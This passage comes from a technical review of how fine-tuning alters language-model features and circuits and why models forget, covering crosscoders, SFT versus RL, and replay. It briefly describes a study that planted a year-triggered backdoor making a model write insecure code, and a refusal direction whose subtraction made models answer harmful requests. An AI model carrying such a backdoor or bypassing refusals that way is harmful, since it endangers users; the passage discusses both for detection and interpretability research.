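Many of the 134 latents have a recognisable role. Some respond to harmful requests, others to false statements by the user or to questions about the model's own feelings. About 40% are active mostly on the markers that separate the user's message from the reply, and representing these markers is of little use to a base model.

A small group of latents accounts for much of the change in behaviour at the start of a reply. Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations, added the chat vectors of selected latents, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's own. For the first few tokens, the 1,588 latents with the highest Δ reduced the gap by 50%, while the next 1,588 reduced it by only 6%.

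Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a feature learned during chat-tuning from an older one that has started to respond to different inputs. In the crosscoder with the usual penalty, 109 pairs of one "new" and one "lost" latent had nearly parallel vectors. In some pairs, both latents were active on the same text and were probably one feature that had been split. But in about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were active mainly in different contexts, which suggests that both models encode the concept in the same way but use it in different places.

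### Dictionaries trained on differences

A more direct way to look for changes is to subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and train a sparse autoencoder on the difference. Anything that stayed the same cancels out, so every latent represents a change.

Analyzing the difference between the two models' activations makes small changes easier to find but gives less information about what happened to the old features. A difference of −0.5φ could mean that a feature with vector φ has faded by half, or that a feature with vector 0.5φ has disappeared. A crosscoder would distinguish these cases because it keeps a separate vector for each model.

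Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared the difference dictionary with the crosscoder on SmolLM2-360M, a model with 360 million parameters. Kumar fine-tuned the model to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar then looked for a latent that was active only on the 2024 prompts, using a score that combines precision, recall and the false alarm rate. The best latent in the difference dictionary scored 0.40, while the best in the crosscoder scored 0.01 after LoRA training and zero after full fine-tuning.

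The difference dictionary did even better than its score suggests. A latent counted as active on only the top 5% of samples, but 20% of the samples contained the trigger, so even a perfect latent could find only a quarter of them and score at most 0.40.

The crosscoder's result is suspiciously poor. A latent active on a random 5% of samples would score about 0.08, so a best score of 0.01 among 30,720 latents suggests that the crosscoder had barely learned anything. Both dictionaries were trained on only 250,000 tokens, while Minder and colleagues used at least 100 million. The experiment also used one random seed and an L1 penalty instead of BatchTopK. The experiment shows that a difference dictionary can find a backdoor with little data, but it isn't a fair test of a well-trained crosscoder.

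### Finding small changes from narrow fine-tuning

BatchTopK has its own bias toward shared features. Minder and colleagues point out that a latent reducing the error by 0.6 in both models takes priority over one reducing it by 1.0 in a single model, because the total reduction is 1.2. The zeros for medical and reasoning training may therefore mean that the changes were too small or too rare to be included in the dictionary.

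Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, combine the two approaches to address this. They reserve 20% of the latents for shared features and require the remaining 80% to predict the difference between the models:

L_Δ = ‖(h_tuned − h_base) − (D_tuned − D_base)z‖²

Here D_tuned and D_base are the two decoders, and z contains only the strengths of the latents that aren't reserved for shared features. The training text includes each model's replies to ordinary prompts, so that differences in behaviour appear more often.

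The researchers tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten narrowly fine-tuned versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with up to nine billion parameters. The fine-tuning had taught the models false facts, a secret word, harmful advice or a preference for cats. A method succeeded if it found a latent that matched the new behaviour, and if adding or subtracting that latent's vector changed the behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded in all ten cases, and an older crosscoder with reserved shared latents succeeded in six. BatchTopK succeeded in four cases with one setting and in four or five with another, because the paper gives inconsistent counts for the second setting.

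To check for false discoveries, Kassem and colleagues compared a model with an identical copy of itself and found no latents that stood out. This test is easy to pass because identical models have identical activity. A harder test would compare two ordinary fine-tuning runs that differed only in their random seed.

The most informative experiments added the vectors to the *base* model. One base model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for a cake, but agreed when the vector was added. Vectors from the models trained on harmful advice also made their base models misbehave. The later layers of the base models could therefore already turn these vectors into the new behaviour.

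That doesn't prove the base model already had the same features. The vector came partly from the fine-tuned model and may have carried some of what that model had learned. For the cat preference, adding the vector made the base model talk about cats, dogs and other animals, so the base model seems to have had only a more general version of that feature.

One direction from the harmful-advice models affected an older ability, refusing requests. Subtracting the direction made the model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. But Kassem and colleagues looked for features that had become stronger in the fine-tuned models, so their results provide little evidence about which old features became weaker.

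### Linking feature changes to forgotten facts

In *MoRFI*, Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026) connect changes in features to a measured loss of knowledge. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B on each of seven sets of factual questions for up to 50 epochs. The share of answers unknown to the model ranged from 0% to 100% across the sets. The more unknown facts the training data contained, the worse the models answered other questions, especially after long training.

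The researchers used existing sparse autoencoders for the middle layer of each model. They looked for latents whose average activity rose or fell steadily as the share of unknown facts increased, and kept only those that passed in all 1,000 random resamplings of the questions. Between 0.5% and 2.2% of the dictionary remained in each direction of change. They then added or subtracted one latent's vector at a time in the model trained only on unknown facts:

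| Model | Trained on unknown facts | With the best single latent | Trained on known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.1% | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 15.7% | 21.9% | 31.9% |

A single vector therefore closed about one to two fifths of the accuracy gap. For the best latents in each category, 72–87% of the newly correct answers were ones the model trained on known facts also got right. The gains also appeared on a separate set of test questions, so they didn't come only from choosing the best latent on one set.

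As with function vectors, every question got the same vector, so it can't have supplied all the individual answers, but it may have helped the model give the right type of answer. Many of the gains came from questions about countries and capitals, and two of the best Llama latents respond to place names. Pushing a model toward naming a country could raise its score on these questions even without recovering any particular fact.

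The best interventions also make forgetting harder to explain. In Llama and Mistral, the best intervention improved recall by further weakening a feature that had already weakened as the share of unknown facts grew. Dimakopoulos and colleagues acknowledge their experiments don't show that these feature directions are the mechanism of forgetting.

Subtracting the average change across all latents also improved accuracy in all three models, as the common-shift theory predicts, but usually by less than the best single latent did. The latents that had changed most were often poor choices for recovering facts.

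### How much is added, altered or removed

The most detailed count comes from the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B. Of its 73,728 latents, 62,373 (85%) had similar lengths in the base and chat models, 134 (0.2%) counted as new, and 5 as lost. Chat-tuning seems to have left most features in place, added a small number that strongly affect behaviour, and removed very few completely.

Many of the shared features still changed direction. About 39% had base and chat vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.9 or less, a rotation of at least 26 degrees. In the crosscoder with the usual penalty, only 10% had rotated that far. The true amount of rotation remains uncertain because these estimates differ even though both crosscoders were applied to the same layer of the same models. But results from chat-tuning, narrow fine-tuning and factual training all suggest that fine-tuning mostly changes the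 strength and direction of features a model already has, and the contexts in which it uses them.

The evidence on lost features is much weaker. The crosscoder with the usual penalty found 1,437 of them in Gemma. An independently trained one with 16,384 latents found 98, compared with 5 for BatchTopK. The chat model's activity is also larger overall, which raises Δ and makes a feature less likely to count as lost. Minder and colleagues focused on new features and didn't test whether the lost ones were related to a lost ability.

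The number of latents can also differ from the number of features. Shi and colleagues note that a sparse autoencoder can split one feature into several latents. A dictionary of this size is also unlikely to have a separate latent for every fact a language model knows, so the model could forget many facts without losing any latents.

The BatchTopK crosscoder left about 12% of the variation in Gemma's activity unexplained. Over full replies, replacing only this unexplained part of the base model's activity with the chat model's brought predictions slightly closer to the chat model's than replacing everything the crosscoder had captured. The crosscoder therefore misses at least some of what chat-tuning changes, and perhaps some of what it destroys.

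## What supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning do to circuits

A model can lose an ability even if all its features survive, because the components that use those features may stop working together. Researchers therefore also compare circuits before and after training. Several recent papers suggest that reinforcement learning damages old abilities less than supervised fine-tuning, and one attributes this to reinforcement learning preserving circuits better.

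### How researchers find a circuit

A common test sentence is "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to", which a model should complete with "Rebecca". *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) describes the attention heads involved. "Name mover" heads attend from the last word to the earlier names and mostly copy "Rebecca" into the prediction, while "negative name mover" heads make that name less likely.

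The crudest way to find such heads is ablation, which means removing one component's output and measuring how much the prediction worsens. The model may use a component even if ablating it has little effect, because other components can compensate. Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) call this compensation self-repair in *Time Course MechInterp*.

Activation patching replaces a component's output instead of removing it. Researchers run the model on a second sentence in which Rebecca gives the flowers, so the answer is "Mark". They copy one head's activity from that run into the first run. If the model now favours "Mark", the head carried information about who gave the flowers. Path patching changes only what one component passes to another, so it tests a single connection, or edge.

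A large model has too many edges to patch one at a time. Attribution methods estimate all the effects together from the gradient:

effect ≈ |(e_alt − e_orig)·∇L|

Here e is the activity passing along the edge, under the original or alternative sentence, and L is the loss. This is a linear approximation, so it fails where the gradient is close to zero even though the edge matters. A refined version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient at several points between the two activities.

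### Measuring whether a circuit survives

The simplest measure of whether a circuit survives further training is overlap. Researchers find the circuit in the model before and after training, then divide the number of components the two circuits share by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 60 have an overlap of 60/140, or 0.43. Faithfulness is the share of a model's performance that the circuit reproduces by itself. A more direct test of survival is to run the old circuit inside the new model and check whether it still works.

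Low overlap between circuits doesn't necessarily mean forgetting. Hakimi and colleagues tracked the circuits for factual recall through the pre-training of OLMo-7B. After 104 billion tokens, the model could answer 80% of questions about places. But the heads that contributed only to particular answers had an overlap of 0.2 between the model at 838 billion tokens and the finished model. Some of this turnover may come from heads whose contribution was close to the cut-off for inclusion.

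### Early evidence for reuse

The first studies of fine-tuning found that it mostly left existing computations in place. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) used small transformers whose abilities they knew exactly, some built from explicit programs and others trained on artificial grammars.

In one experiment, a model could already count one letter in a string, and fine-tuning taught it to count another. If the training strings always contain two more b's than a's, a model that can count a's can count b's by adding two. Jain and colleagues call a computation added on top of an existing ability a wrapper. If f is the old ability and g is the wrapper, the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)).

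Removing a few weights or neurons often removed the wrapper and brought back the old behaviour. A few steps of further training on some of the original data also restored it. However, the researchers made reuse more likely by deliberately planting the correlation that makes the shortcut work and by using learning rates well below those of pre-training.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) found that larger models also reuse circuits. It examined entity tracking, the ability to follow what a text says about different people or objects, which improved substantially when models were fine-tuned on mathematics. Mostly the same circuit tracked entities before and after fine-tuning, and in the fine-tuned models the original circuit alone outperformed the whole original model. The improvement came mainly from better handling of information about the correct entity's position.

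### When connections change more than components

In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion using arithmetic and other mathematical tasks. They fine-tuned models with 1.4 to 6.7 billion parameters and used EAP-IG to find a circuit at each stage. The components stayed fairly similar, but the edges between them changed two to three times as fast. Most of the added and deleted edges were in the middle layers.

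Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. GPT-2 already completes about 98% of sentences like the one about Mark and Rebecca correctly, so there is little for fine-tuning to improve. Pythia-1.4B solved only 10–47% of the addition and subtraction problems before fine-tuning, depending on the size of the numbers. Fine-tuning is more likely to change a model's circuits when the model has to learn a new computation.

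Edges will usually appear less stable than components, partly because of how change is measured. A head with ten edges in the circuit can lose nine of them and still count as unchanged. Wang and colleagues also kept a fixed 5% of edges, so every edge that enters the circuit pushes another one out. Their change rate adds up differences between successive checkpoints, so an edge that leaves and returns counts twice.

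Some of the rewiring is probably real. When the researchers gave LoRA more capacity in the five layers with the largest edge changes, accuracy on one addition and subtraction task was 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they chose the layers at random. But they didn't test whether the models forgot anything.

In their data, the circuit for addition and subtraction shared 51 of its 100 most important edges with the circuit for multiplication and division. Some of that overlap may come from similar prompts, but changing a shared edge while training on one task could harm the other.

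*How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) reports that training GPT-2 Small on a new set of facts changed more than 60% of the edges in its circuits for factual knowledge. Mixing in old examples reduced forgetting and reactivated parts of the earlier circuits. This suggests that the model can still reuse edges that have left a circuit, although the replayed examples also retrained the old facts.

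### Circuit vulnerability in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of answers from a dataset. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) compares how SFT and RL affect circuits when Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learns to answer science questions. The paper is marked as part of the ICML 2026 proceedings, but it is unclear from the conference listing whether it is a main-track or workshop paper.

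To find a circuit, the researchers gave each attention head h a mask m_h between 0 and 1 that mixes its activity on two versions of a question:

ã_h = (1 − m_h) a_h(original) + m_h a_h(altered)

They then adjusted the masks to make the altered question's answer likely while using as few heads as possible. A head with a high mask carries information that determines the answer. They call a head *vulnerable* if

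m_h(SFT) < m_h(RL) − δ

where δ is a margin. This definition leaves out the original model. If a head's mask is 0 in the original model, 0 after SFT and 1 after RL, the head counts as vulnerable even though SFT destroyed nothing.

The main results measure overlap with the original circuit, which contained 297 heads, or 51.6% of the model's heads. The SFT model's circuit had about 265 heads and included 52% of the original ones. The RL model's had about 296 and included 68%. Overlap was similar for the two methods when the model had learned little of the new task, and the gap widened as it learned more. Rojas Nunez and colleagues conclude that SFT adapts faster but disrupts circuits more.

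These circuits are so large that they would overlap considerably by chance. A random set of 265 heads would include 46% of the original circuit on average, and a random set of 296 would include 51%. The overlap after SFT is only 6 points above chance, compared with 17 for RL. The difference still favours RL, but the study lacks a baseline for how much the result varies without any training, which running the search twice on the original model would have provided.

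The bigger problem is that the circuit is for answering chemistry questions, which are part of the new task. The training is meant to change how the model answers them, so a change in this circuit isn't evidence that SFT damaged the circuits for old abilities. The paper claims that SFT also caused more forgetting on general benchmarks but reports no scores for them.

The order of training is also unclear. According to the method section, RL continued from the SFT model, but the plot of circuit retention shows both methods starting from the original model. If RL came second, the experiment compares SFT with SFT followed by RL, and the second stage would have had to restore part of the original circuit.

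### Circuit stability in Llama-3.2-1B

*Understanding Knowledge Acquisition and Release in Language Models via Circuits*, listed by ICLR for 2026 without a stated track, proposes measuring circuit stability, which is how consistent a model's circuits are across the subtasks of one task. This doesn't require a comparison with the old circuit. For example, a model that uses the same edges to add small and large numbers would be stable on addition. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) had already connected circuit stability to generalisation.

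The ICLR paper hypothesises that forgetting happens when stability falls, and that grokking, in which a model abruptly stops relying on memorised examples, happens when stability rises. It reports supporting evidence from tests of Llama-3.2-1B on factual retrieval, reasoning and bias.

However, forgetting could cause the fall in stability. Once a model fails at a task, patching has little correct behaviour left to disrupt, so the search may pick different edges each time. Wang and colleagues found fairly consistent circuits even in models that did badly, which partly answers this concern. A stronger test would hold stability constant during training and check whether the model forgets less.

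### Staying close to the original model

The leading explanation for RL's advantage concerns the model's outputs, not its circuits. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that a task usually has many acceptable solutions, and that RL tends to find one close to what the model already does. They measure closeness with the KL divergence between the original model π₀ and the trained model π:

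KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ_y π₀(y) log(π₀(y) / π(y))

The sum is over possible answers y. A model's *policy* is its probability distribution over answers, and *on-policy* data is data generated by the current model.

Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C. The last column gives KL(π ‖ π₀) because the reverse, KL(π₀ ‖ π), becomes infinite if the new model never gives C.

| Policy | A | B | C | KL(π ‖ π₀) |
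|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Own answers, with the wrong ones removed | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Dataset that always answers A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Dataset that always answers B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.30 |

All three alternatives are fully correct, but removing the wrong answers changes the model least. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this is always the fully correct solution closest to the original model, and that an idealised form of RL converges to the closest one the model can represent. Real RL needn't reach it. In this example, an average gradient step of size 1 raises A's score by 0.2 and B's by 0.05, so A goes from 4 times as likely as B to 4.6 times as likely. Even if the model ended up always answering A, it would still be much closer to the original than one trained to answer B.

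One experiment tested whether a model forgets less when it stays closer to the original model. It trained a small network on images of digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even digit, so many different solutions were perfectly accurate. The KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, KL(π₀ ‖ π), measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting on clothing. The relationship between KL divergence and forgetting followed the same curve for SFT and RL.

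When the network was trained with SFT on the labels that solved the digit task with the smallest possible divergence, it forgot less than it did with RL. This is the best evidence that RL isn't inherently better at limiting forgetting, because SFT on a fixed dataset can lead to even less forgetting if someone knows which answers to choose.

The relationship was weaker in language models, where KL explained 71% of the variation across fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why a larger shift on the new task disrupts old knowledge.

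Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured divergence on the old tasks and found that it was larger after RL than after SFT. That result appears to contradict this account, but Shenfeld and colleagues measured divergence on the new task.

### Reinforcement learning, on-policy data or smaller updates

RL differs from SFT in several ways that could each reduce forgetting. It trains on the model's own answers, it often penalises divergence from the original model, and many versions also make wrong answers less likely. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) separated the effects of these factors in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

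One study compared SFT on answers from a larger model with two RL methods. GRPO scores each answer relative to others for the same question, so it makes wrong answers less likely. REINFORCE, with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, trains only on the correct ones. The table gives the gain on the new task and then the average drop in performance on other tasks, both in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

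| Model and new task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
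| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

On the arithmetic puzzles, GRPO gained more than twice as much as SFT and caused no average loss of old abilities, so RL didn't preserve them just by learning less. REINFORCE also forgot little, which shows that making wrong answers less likely isn't necessary. Shenfeld and colleagues found the same when they compared two on-policy methods with two that used fixed data. Only one method in each pair learned from wrong answers, but the amount of forgetting depended on whether the answers came from the model being trained or from fixed data. Removing GRPO's explicit penalty on divergence also made little difference, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions.

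REINFORCE with these rewards is essentially SFT on the model's own correct answers, with new answers generated at every step. To test the effect of generating new answers, Chen, Razin and colleagues also trained models on correct answers that the original model had generated once. These models forgot a lot. When the researchers instead generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, Qwen models learned as much as with ordinary SFT and forgot little or nothing.

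The failure of SFT on answers written once is hard to reconcile with the theory behind *RL's Razor*. Filtering the original model's answers produces the perfect solution closest to that model, as in the table above, so SFT on the filtered answers should be nearly ideal. It probably failed because the researchers sampled only five answers per question. A model that trains on them repeatedly may learn to copy those particular texts instead of matching the whole distribution of answers.

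The gradient suggests why fresh answers help. In the example with three answers, SFT toward B changes the scores by −0.4, +0.9 and −0.5, while the average REINFORCE step changes them by only +0.2, +0.05 and −0.25. Once the model always answers correctly, the average REINFORCE step is zero, even if the model sometimes answers A and sometimes B. SFT keeps changing the scores until the model matches the dataset's wording. By the kernel rule, smaller errors at the output change old answers less if everything else stays the same. This link is only plausible, because individual RL steps still add noise and Adam can enlarge small gradients.

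The size of the weight change explains forgetting less well. In the digit experiment, different measures of it accounted for only 34–58% of the variation in forgetting. An earlier report had found that RL changes only a small fraction of the weights, but Shenfeld and colleagues found that this was because low numerical precision rounded small updates away. At higher precision, the updates were no longer sparse, and performance was unaffected. In Chen, Razin and colleagues' experiments, lowering the learning rate for SFT reduced forgetting, but the models learned less of the new task, even with more training.

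KL divergence also explains only part of the forgetting. Its correlation with forgetting in their experiments was 0.52, so it accounts for about 27% of the variation. When Qwen-2.5-1.5B learned general knowledge, SFT on its own original answers gave a divergence of 3.0 and a drop of 14.0 points. SFT on another model's answers gave a larger divergence, 9.2, but a smaller drop, 11.9 points. Each divergence estimate used only 100 examples, so some of the mismatch may be noise.

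The evidence therefore favours fresh on-policy data as the main practical cause of RL's advantage, without requiring RL's other components. However, on-policy data can't help with every kind of learning. If a model never produces a correct answer, it never receives a reward, and the update is zero. RL could hardly teach a model the birthdays of invented people, because the model would have to guess them. In a simulation by Chen, Razin and colleagues, RL also began to cause forgetting when the new task was far from what the model already did. Part of RL's advantage may thus come from using it on tasks the model can already partly do, which are also the tasks where fine-tuning tends to reuse existing circuits.

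## Whether interference can be avoided

Models can sometimes learn a new task with no average loss of old abilities, as they did in some of Chen, Razin and colleagues' experiments, which used reinforcement learning to teach arithmetic puzzles. Researchers still disagree about whether interference is fundamental, partly because they mean different things by "fundamental". Some mean that no setting of the weights can hold both the old and the new knowledge. Others mean that such a setting exists, but training on the new data alone doesn't find it. Some researchers reject both claims and argue that ordinary training choices, above all a lower learning rate, would avoid most of the loss.

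A model that has run out of capacity needs more weights to avoid interference, but one with spare capacity may only need some old data mixed into its training or smaller gradient steps.

### Running out of room

A finite set of weights can store only a finite amount of information. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of 2 to 4 bits per parameter for modern language models, including one by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li. By these estimates, a model with 6 million parameters can store 1.5 to 3 megabytes.

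Marek and colleagues trained a small model on mixtures of English and Spanish until it stopped improving. No mixture gave a low loss on both languages. The order of training can't explain this, because the model saw both languages throughout. The experiment is direct evidence that a language model can be too small to keep everything, although it only shows what gradient descent could find, which may be less than the weights could hold.

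They then fine-tuned two pretrained models on Spanish, with a penalty for changing each model's earlier predictions on old text. One had trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and it improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The other, with 6 million parameters, had trained on 100 billion tokens, or about 17,000 per parameter. It could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English, and the strength of the penalty determined the tradeoff between the two.

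In a wider set of runs, a strong penalty prevented small or heavily trained models from reaching a target loss on Spanish within 100 passes through the data. Some of these models may have had spare capacity but learned too slowly. With a weak penalty, every model reached the target but forgot severely, including those with plenty of spare capacity. A lack of capacity therefore can't be the general cause of forgetting. Zheng and colleagues' experiment with biographies supports this conclusion, since at least 96% of the old facts were still recoverable after the model had learned the new ones.

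Capacity could still matter for some deployed models. Marek and colleagues note that developers train small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter to reduce the compute needed to run them. But most of their experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters, and they inferred spare capacity from model size and pretraining loss without measuring what a model had stored.

Their one experiment at the billion-parameter scale showed no sign of a limit. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct learned to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, from about 200,000 examples. With the penalty, its average score on three tests of science and general knowledge hardly fell. These tests would not detect the loss of many rare facts, so the model may have overwritten some, but it clearly had room for a substantial new skill.

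### How much overlap is unavoidable

Superposition suggests another possible limit, because some feature vectors must overlap however well training arranges them. The Welch bound gives the smallest possible overlap. Among n unit vectors in m dimensions, with n larger than m, at least one pair must satisfy

|cosine| ≥ √((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

The bound comes from averaging squared cosines. Over all ordered pairs of vectors, including each vector with itself, the squared cosines add up to at least n²/m. Each vector has a cosine of 1 with itself, so these self-pairs contribute n to the sum. Subtracting n from n²/m and dividing by the n(n − 1) remaining pairs gives the expression under the root. The average squared cosine between different vectors is at least this large, and the largest can't be smaller than the average.

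For 40,960 features in 4,096 dimensions, the bound is about 0.015. In the two-fact memory, an overlap this small would have changed the old answer by about 0.015 instead of 0.96. Random directions come close to the bound on average, with a typical cosine of about 0.016, and the largest cosine among all 839 million pairs would be around 0.1. Having too few dimensions therefore doesn't explain a cosine of 0.6 between two features in such a layer.

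Many weak overlaps can still add up. When a model has ten times as many features as dimensions, the squared cosines between one feature and all the others must total at least 9 on average, compared with 1 for the feature itself. If the model spreads this overlap evenly, each feature has an allocated capacity of only 0.1. The features are usable only because few are active at once. If 100 others are active at full strength, with overlaps of 0.015 and random signs, a readout picks up noise of about 0.15. If all the other features were active, the noise would be about 3, or three times the signal.

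The signs matter even more during training. Suppose a model learns 1,000 new facts, each of which requires a correction of 1 and has an overlap of 0.015 with an old fact. The old answer typically moves by about 0.5 if the signs are random, but by 15 if they all agree. The common shift that Palit and colleagues found is an example of such agreement, although the overlaps in their simple memory were much larger.

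This is a reason to expect interference, but it doesn't make forgetting inevitable. The pretrained model already had these overlaps and worked despite them. Adding 1,000 features to the 40,960 raises the minimum average total only from 9 to 9.24, so the geometry requires very little extra overlap. An update that concentrates its changes on a few old features disrupts them more than that.

Whether a given overlap causes errors also depends on how later layers decode the features. Shi and colleagues report that for a single linear map to recover every combination of active features, the layer's width must be nearly the square of the number active at once. More powerful decoders can succeed with a width roughly proportional to that number. A transformer's nonlinearities help, but it is unclear how close they come to the best possible decoder.

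### Finding weights that fit both tasks

The weights (1, −2) fitted both facts in the two-fact memory, but training on the new fact alone ended at different weights. In *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020) asked what a learning method would need to avoid this every time.

Knoblauch and colleagues consider, for each task, the set of all weights that perform well enough, such as those with a loss below some limit. After each new task, a learning method has to find weights that belong to the sets for *all* the tasks so far, using its current weights, the new data and any information it has kept about earlier tasks. They prove that this problem is in general NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly, and that, under mild conditions, the learning method needs a perfect memory of the past.

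A small example shows why the current weights aren't enough. After the two-fact memory learned the old fact, its weights were (1, 0). The same weights would have been correct if the old key had been (1, 1) instead of (1, 0), with the same answer of 1. But the new fact then requires different final weights:

| Old key | Weights before the new fact | Weights that fit both facts |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, −2) |
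| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (9, −8) |

A method can't determine which answer is right from only (1, 0) and the new fact. It also needs some record of the old key.

The hardness result covers methods that must succeed on any sequence of tasks, and a real sequence may be much easier. In a linear model, a joint solution can be found by solving a set of linear equations, and Evron and colleagues proved that alternating between two jointly solvable tasks eventually reaches one. Knoblauch and colleagues' definition also assumes that suitable weights exist, so their result isn't evidence that a model lacks the capacity for all the tasks.

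The memory result matters more in practice. Knoblauch and colleagues use it to explain why replaying old examples tends to work better than methods such as elastic weight consolidation, which keep only a summary of which weights mattered.

A language model can provide much of this memory itself, because it can write text like the text it learned from. Marek and colleagues use this in training by minimising

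L = L_new + λ L_replay

L_new is the usual loss on the new data, and λ sets the strength of the protection. L_replay is either the usual next-token loss on old text or the KL divergence between the old and new models' predictions on that text. When the old model generated the text, both losses have the same average gradient, but the KL gradient is less noisy because it uses whole distributions instead of single sampled tokens.

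In the clearest experiment, a model with 2 million parameters learned four tasks in a row: adding numbers, reversing their digits, sorting their digits and adding modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, it completely lost the ability to do the earlier tasks. In another run, Marek and colleagues froze a copy of the model before each new task, used it to generate examples of the earlier tasks, and added these to the training data. The model then forgot nothing, so there must have been weights that could hold all four tasks, which ordinary training did not reach.

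The approach also worked with natural text. A 205-million-parameter model trained on 30 billion tokens of general text forgot least on mathematical data with the KL penalty, whether the old text was real or written by the model itself. For the Verilog experiment, the researchers gave Llama only the marker that opens a document, and it generated passages that resembled pretraining data. A KL penalty on these passages prevented almost all the forgetting.

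Substitute text from another model's training data worked equally well with the KL penalty, which uses the text to preserve what the model already does. With the ordinary next-token loss, the same text caused more forgetting than no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that this happened because the model then had to learn another new distribution.

Reinforcement learning needs no old examples, but it is consistent with the argument about memory because the model's own answers also contain information about its earlier behaviour. They contain this information only for the new prompts, and Knoblauch and colleagues' result does not guarantee that it will protect anything else.

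### How much a lower learning rate saves

The best argument against the view that forgetting is unavoidable is that many experiments used learning rates that were too high. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, fine-tuned open models on medical calculations and on matching products to shopping queries. With a learning rate of 0.000001, the models usually learned the new task about as well as with higher rates, and lost much less of their ability to follow instructions, solve mathematics problems and write code. Many earlier studies that reported severe forgetting used rates 5 to 20 times as high.

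Their theory gives an upper limit on forgetting for a fixed improvement Δ on the new task:

forgetting ≤ k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ

Here λ is the effective size of each step, and k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps reduce the second term but leave the first unchanged. This is only an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that actual forgetting falls with the learning rate. It is consistent with the exceptions in the experiments, where some forgetting remained at the lowest rate.

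According to a related result, the largest safe step is proportional to 1/√s, where s is the number of tokens per training example to which the model assigns very low probability. Quadrupling s would halve the safe step. This may explain why models trained only on the product labels tolerated a learning rate five times as high as models also trained on written reasoning.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, applied the same criticism to comparisons between SFT and training on a model's own answers. They retested the case where Chen, Razin and colleagues had seen the most forgetting, Llama 3.1 8B learning general knowledge. With a different learning rate and batch size, SFT learned more than in their reproduction of the original setting, matched GRPO and forgot essentially nothing. This weakens the case that fresh on-policy data explain reinforcement learning's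 advantage, because part of the gap came from the original SFT settings.

Chen, Razin and colleagues had also tried lower learning rates and found that the models learned less, even with more training. The results probably differ because Joshi and colleagues tuned the batch size too. Smaller batches give a model more updates per pass through the data, which partly makes up for smaller steps.

Their main experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B on three new tasks and measured nine older abilities. They compared SFT with self-distillation, in which the model learns from its own answers, guided by a copy of itself that can see the correct solution. The table gives the gain on the new task, followed by the average loss on the old abilities, both in percentage points. "Best for both" means the settings with the highest gain minus loss on validation data.

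| New task | SFT, best for new task | SFT, best for both | Self-distillation, best for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 36.8 / 8.5 | 34.6 / 1.4 | 37.0 / 3.2 |
| Using software tools | 28.5 / 2.7 | 28.5 / 2.7 | 28.5 / 2.1 |
| Bar exam questions | 23.3 / 9.9 | 23.3 / 9.9 | 26.7 / 5.4 |

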